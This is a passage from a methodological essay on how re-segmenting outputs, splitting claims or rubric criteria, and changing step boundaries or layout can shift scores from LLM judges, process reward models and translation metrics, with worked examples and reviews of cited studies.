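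Alternatively, the judge can see the context. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a fact-checking procedure that splits a claim into atomic facts and then verifies each fact again with the full claim alongside it. If a drift disappears when the judge has this context for both the original and the re-segmented units, broken references probably caused it.

Huang proposes three measures of a split's quality, each of which relies on a model that decides whether one text supports another:

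- Completeness is the probability that the merged pieces and the original support each other's content, and falls when a split loses something.
- Correctness is the share of pieces that the original supports, and falls when a split adds something.
- Semantic entropy groups pieces that overlap in meaning and calculates −Σ P(C) log P(C), where P(C) is the share of pieces in group C.

With natural logarithms, four distinct pieces have an entropy of log 4, or 1.39. If two of the four overlap, the entropy falls to 1.04. Because more pieces also raise the entropy, a tester should compare it with the logarithm of the number of pieces. An entropy below that logarithm means the evaluator may count the same information twice.

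These measures depend on the accuracy of the model that produces them. Huang's model was right in 99.1% of cases on its own test data, compared with 89.5% to 94.3% for four existing models. On MultiNLI, a general test of whether one sentence follows from another, it was right in only 72.0% of cases, and all four existing models did better. Huang created the incomplete examples by discarding whole claims, which is probably easier to detect than the loss of a qualifier such as "according to her brother". Someone should therefore read a random sample of the splits that pass, as well as those that fail.

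If a split fails and can't be repaired, the tester should drop that answer from every version before seeing any scores. The result then covers only answers that the tool can split cleanly.

Splitting an assessment makes it harder for the judge to notice what the whole answer leaves out, even when the set of pieces is complete and each piece is correct. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring rubrics, cites a finding by Zhang that judges with a detailed rubric beat judges of single criteria on tasks that require completeness. The added difficulty would be a real effect of the boundaries, and a content check on the pieces wouldn't find it.

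### Locating the drift

Once the boundaries are the likely cause, the tester can find out which part of the evaluator responds to them by changing one stage at a time:

1. Recount the original verdicts. Each new piece inherits the verdict of the unit it came from, and the tester applies the scoring formula to the new list. This takes no judge calls and adds no noise, so any change comes from the formula.
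2. Judge the original partition again. This gives the judge's rescoring noise.
3. Judge the new partition. Any difference from the recounted score, beyond the noise, comes from new verdicts.

If the evaluator divides the text itself, the tester should also run the divider several times on each version and compare the lists of units. If the lists are the same and the judge receives only the list, a change in layout can't have affected the score.

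In the Curie answer, splitting the unsupported claim into three supported pieces and one unsupported piece raises precision from 83.3% to 88.9%, a gain of 5.6 points. If all four pieces kept the original "unsupported" verdict, precision would be 5/9, or 55.6%. The larger number of units therefore lowers precision by 27.8 points, and the new verdicts raise it by 33.3.

Working backwards gives a different answer. If a claim counts as supported only when all its pieces are, the new verdicts still give five supported claims out of six. The judge's old and new verdicts are therefore consistent, and the whole 5.6 points comes from partial credit in the formula. Both calculations are right, and they differ because the effects of the two stages depend on each other. For splits, the backward calculation is usually more helpful because it distinguishes an inconsistent judge from a formula that rewards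 detail.

The all-pieces rule assumes that every piece is a necessary part of the original. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) includes a prompt for splitting scoring criteria into necessary parts. The rule doesn't fit a criterion that a response can meet in any one of several ways.

The rule can also turn noise into drift. Suppose a judge accepts any true claim 95% of the time. If a true claim is split into four pieces and the verdicts are independent, all four pass only 81% of the time. The expected score falls even though the judge hasn't changed, and more repeats won't raise it.

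Process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning, show how much the formula for combining scores matters. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines three options: the minimum, the last step's score and the average. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also considers the product. In the table, six steps become nine. Both before and after the change, each step's score has an expected value of 0.9 and independent, roughly normal noise with an SD of 0.05.

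| Formula | Six steps | Nine steps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.531 | 0.387 | −0.144 |
| Minimum | 0.837 | 0.826 | −0.011 |
| Average | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 |
| Last step | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 |

The product falls by 14 points on a 100-point scale even though the model rates individual steps exactly as before. A tester can calculate all four scores from the same stored step scores. If only the product drifts, she should change the formula before looking for a fault in the model. The average can also drift, because splitting a weak step into several weak steps gives that part of the work more weight.

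*Rubricon* (2026) contains a large-scale recount. It pools the criteria of five draft rubrics and scores the combined rubric from the verdicts already collected for each draft. The average correlation with human rubrics rose from 0.364 for the selected draft to 0.402 for the pooled rubric. New noise in the verdicts can't explain the gain, because the judge wasn't called again. But the pooled rubrics averaged 103.2 criteria per task instead of 20.6, and some of those criteria covered content missing from the selected draft, so the comparison changed the content as well as the number of units.

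With retrieval metrics, chunk size affects both what the system retrieves and how the metric counts it. The top five chunks contain 1,000 words if each has 200, but only 500 if each has 100. Comparing the top five 200-word chunks with the top ten 100-word chunks keeps the amount of text constant. Marking relevant passages in the source document rather than in the chunks keeps the relevant text constant too.

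### Claim dividers tested on fixed texts

Yorke compared changes to a judge's instructions with unchanged reruns. A search found no studies that do the same for re-segmented outputs. Several studies are similar but control for different things.

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner and colleagues used FActScore to score 500 existing biographies from each of 12 language models, changing only the divider. The texts stayed fixed, so differences in the average score had to come from the evaluator. Counting only claims supported by the sentence they came from, their own divider produced an average of 42.3 per biography, while the least detailed divider produced 20.0.

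The paper describes no repeated runs of an unchanged divider, but noise is still unlikely to explain large differences in averages over 6,000 biographies. Even if rescoring noise had an SD of 6 points per biography, as in the running example, it would add only about 0.08 points to the standard error of the mean.

One of the paper's side experiments also works as a rough sham. Reducing the number of fixed examples in a divider's prompt from seven to one hardly changed the number of claims and changed the average FActScore by 0.06%. The divider was run again for this test, so the result suggests that rerunning it had little effect on the average, though the difference in a single comparison could be small by chance.

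It is harder to show that the boundaries caused the differences, because the dividers also changed the content. One, based on grammatical parsing, turned a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil". Only 86% of its claims had support in the original sentence. Two others produced claims that repeated earlier ones with a detail added, so one wrong detail could count against several claims.

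Wanner and colleagues checked for added content by removing claims that the original sentence didn't support and recalculating FActScore. This removed about four claims per biography for the parsing-based divider, but only 0.2 for the least detailed one. The score rose in 80 of 84 comparisons, so invented claims had been lowering it. The filter doesn't detect missing content or duplicates. Huang similarly objects that the paper's quality measure, which counts supported claims, would give a divider a higher score for paraphrasing the same claim many times.

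The effect of a divider may not carry over to another judge. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that splitting claims helps with some verifiers and input lengths but not others. A tester who has found the drift in one judge should therefore repeat the third step above before assuming that another judge behaves the same way.

### Rubric criteria split with predicted signs

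*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) controls for changes in the judge differently, by having the same grader score the same responses before and after a rubric change. It uses HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark in which a language model grades responses against criteria written by physicians. It replaces a criterion worth P points with N narrower ones worth P/N each and leaves the rest of the rubric unchanged.

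The direction of the change should depend on the type of criterion. Suppose a response contains two of the three things mentioned in a six-point criterion. If the criterion requires all three, the response gets 0 points before the split and 4 after it. If any one of the three is enough, it gets 6 points before and 4 after. For criteria that deduct points, the directions reverse.

A grader that had become more lenient between the two rounds would raise both kinds of score, so opposite changes are evidence that the split caused them. But if splitting had no effect and the two changes were independent, noise would still produce the predicted directions about a quarter of the time. The tester therefore needs an uncertainty interval for each change. She can also regrade unchanged criteria to check directly whether the grading has changed.

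This design splits the criteria and leaves the output whole, but the same reasoning applies to splitting claims. Splitting supported claims should raise precision, and splitting entirely false ones should lower it. A tester can check both predictions by grouping the answers by the type of claim she splits. A judge that had become harsher, or that scored long lists lower in general, would not produce both changes.

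Dividing a criterion's points equally among its pieces also prevents a split from increasing the criterion's weight. If each of the four pieces of the supported Curie claim counted as a quarter of a claim, precision would stay at 83.3%. But when the unsupported claim splits into three right pieces and one wrong one, the same weighting gives 5.75/6, or 95.8%, so partial credit would still raise the score.

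### Reasoning steps

Many process reward models treat every new line as a new step. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), this can lead a model to penalise valid reasoning because a line break splits it at an awkward point. Moving a line break changes both the step boundaries and the layout, so a tester can't tell from that alone which one changed the score.

*Beyond the First Error* (2025) describes a way to separate layout from unit boundaries, although it was meant for preparing training data. It replaces all line breaks with spaces, then has a language model divide the reasoning into steps by meaning. Replacing the line breaks in both versions of an output would remove the original layout, and explicit markers could then show the model where each version's steps begin. The tester would still have to check that the language model copied the reasoning without editing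 it.

*EST-PRM* (2026) tests two changes that should leave reasoning quality unchanged. One inserts redundant steps that restate or verify earlier ones, and the other reorders steps while keeping each step after those it depends on. The paper reports that different models had different weaknesses. Only the reordering is a re-segmentation in the strict sense. The inserted steps also make the text longer and more repetitive, so a tester would need a version with the same extra sentences but no extra boundaries to isolate the effect of step count.

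Sampling noise may be less of a problem with a reward model that calculates its scores directly instead of writing a verdict. It doesn't sample any text, so its reruns should be nearly identical. A few reruns are enough to check this, and then most of the effort can go into the other controls.

It also helps to check which step has the lowest score. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* found that for some models it was often the final step, which usually contains the answer. For these models, splitting an early step might not change the minimum, but separating the answer from the reasoning before it could change the minimum a lot.

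### Speech translation

Systems that translate continuous speech produce their own sentence breaks, which rarely match those in the human reference translation. A tool therefore has to re-segment the output to align it with the reference before a metric can compare the two segment by segment.

Post and Hoang (2025), in *Effects of automatic alignment on speech translation metrics*, studied mwerSegmenter, the usual realignment tool, and describe its behaviour as "noisy and not well understood". They found that realignment had little effect on how COMET, a neural translation metric, ranked the systems, but this doesn't show that the scores stayed the same.

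The tool can also hide errors. *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (2025) reports that when a translation contains an invented sentence, mwerSegmenter attaches it to an arbitrary neighbour, and the metric may then miss the error. All the words are still there, so a check for lost content would pass. Recounting the old verdicts wouldn't reveal the problem either, because none of them covers the new combination. The tester would have to score both partitions to find it.

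*How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) re-segments automatic transcripts of the speech and measures their meaning with LASER, a system that represents sentences from different languages as comparable vectors. The semantic scores were 2% to 3% lower than for manual transcripts. This loss combines speech recognition errors with any damage from re-segmentation. Segmenting the automatic transcripts correctly by hand would separate the two.

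### Line breaks and layout

Adding line breaks resembles a mild form of re-segmentation only if they go in the text being evaluated. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven judges with typos, synonyms and up to three extra line breaks. They made all these changes in the judge's instructions and left the evaluated text alone, so their results concern prompt wording and layout, not how an output is divided into units.

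They fitted a model from educational testing that estimates each text's underlying quality, and calculated how tightly these estimates cluster within each rating. To measure consistency, they took the standard deviation of this figure across the original prompt and its three altered versions, and divided it by the mean. They consider values below 0.1 acceptable. For GPT-4o-mini's ratings of news summaries, the value was 0.04 for relevance but 0.60 for fluency.

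The measure combines all three kinds of change, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the line breaks. The judges ran at temperature zero, and the paper doesn't describe rerunning any prompt unchanged. Running the original prompt four times and calculating the same measure would show how much of the 0.60 could be noise.

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, came closer to the comparison needed here. They had judges score unchanged duplicates as well as texts with a changed layout. Their three layout tests altered the blank lines between paragraphs, the spaces within lines and the indentation. The table averages results from four judges on three benchmarks. In PERSUADE, judges grade student essays from 1 to 6. In HarmBench and FORTRESS, they mostly give yes-or-no verdicts on safety. A match means the judge gave the expected score.

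| Test | PERSUADE, matches | PERSUADE, mean absolute error | HarmBench, matches | FORTRESS, matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged duplicates | 37.5% | 0.83 | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout test 1 | 35.0% | 1.30 | 61.7% | 72.5% |
| Layout test 2 | 52.5% | 0.50 | 55.0% | 82.5% |
| Layout test 3 | 40.0% | 0.68 | 50.0% | 80.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes of format reduce reliability more than changes of wording do. They don't subtract the results for duplicates, and subtracting them weakens the case considerably for the essays. Judges matched the expected score for 35.0% to 52.5% of essays with a new layout and 37.5% of unchanged duplicates. Two of the three layouts did better than the duplicates, which is hard to explain as an effect of layout.

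Each essay test had only ten samples, or 40 judgments across the four judges. Even if those judgments were independent, the difference between two such percentages would have a standard error of about 11 points, so the second layout's 15-point advantage could be chance. The first layout had a clearly larger average error than the duplicates, 1.30 against 0.83, so it may have had an effect that the share of exact matches doesn't show. On HarmBench, all three layouts scored 6.5 to 18.2 points below the duplicates. This is better evidence of a layout effect, but the sample was still small.

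An evaluator that is consistently harsh or lenient can also give the same score on every run and still miss the expected score every time. On the duplicate essays, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the expected scores but were off by 0.9 points on average, which looks more like consistent harshness or leniency than noise.

GPT-4o-mini produced the altered versions, and Dev and colleagues reviewed them and found none that needed editing. For layout changes, a short script would be safer than a language model because it can insert blank lines without changing any words. A tester could then score each essay several times in both layouts, subtract the variation in each judge's repeated scores of the same layout, and see how much of the remaining difference comes from the blank lines.
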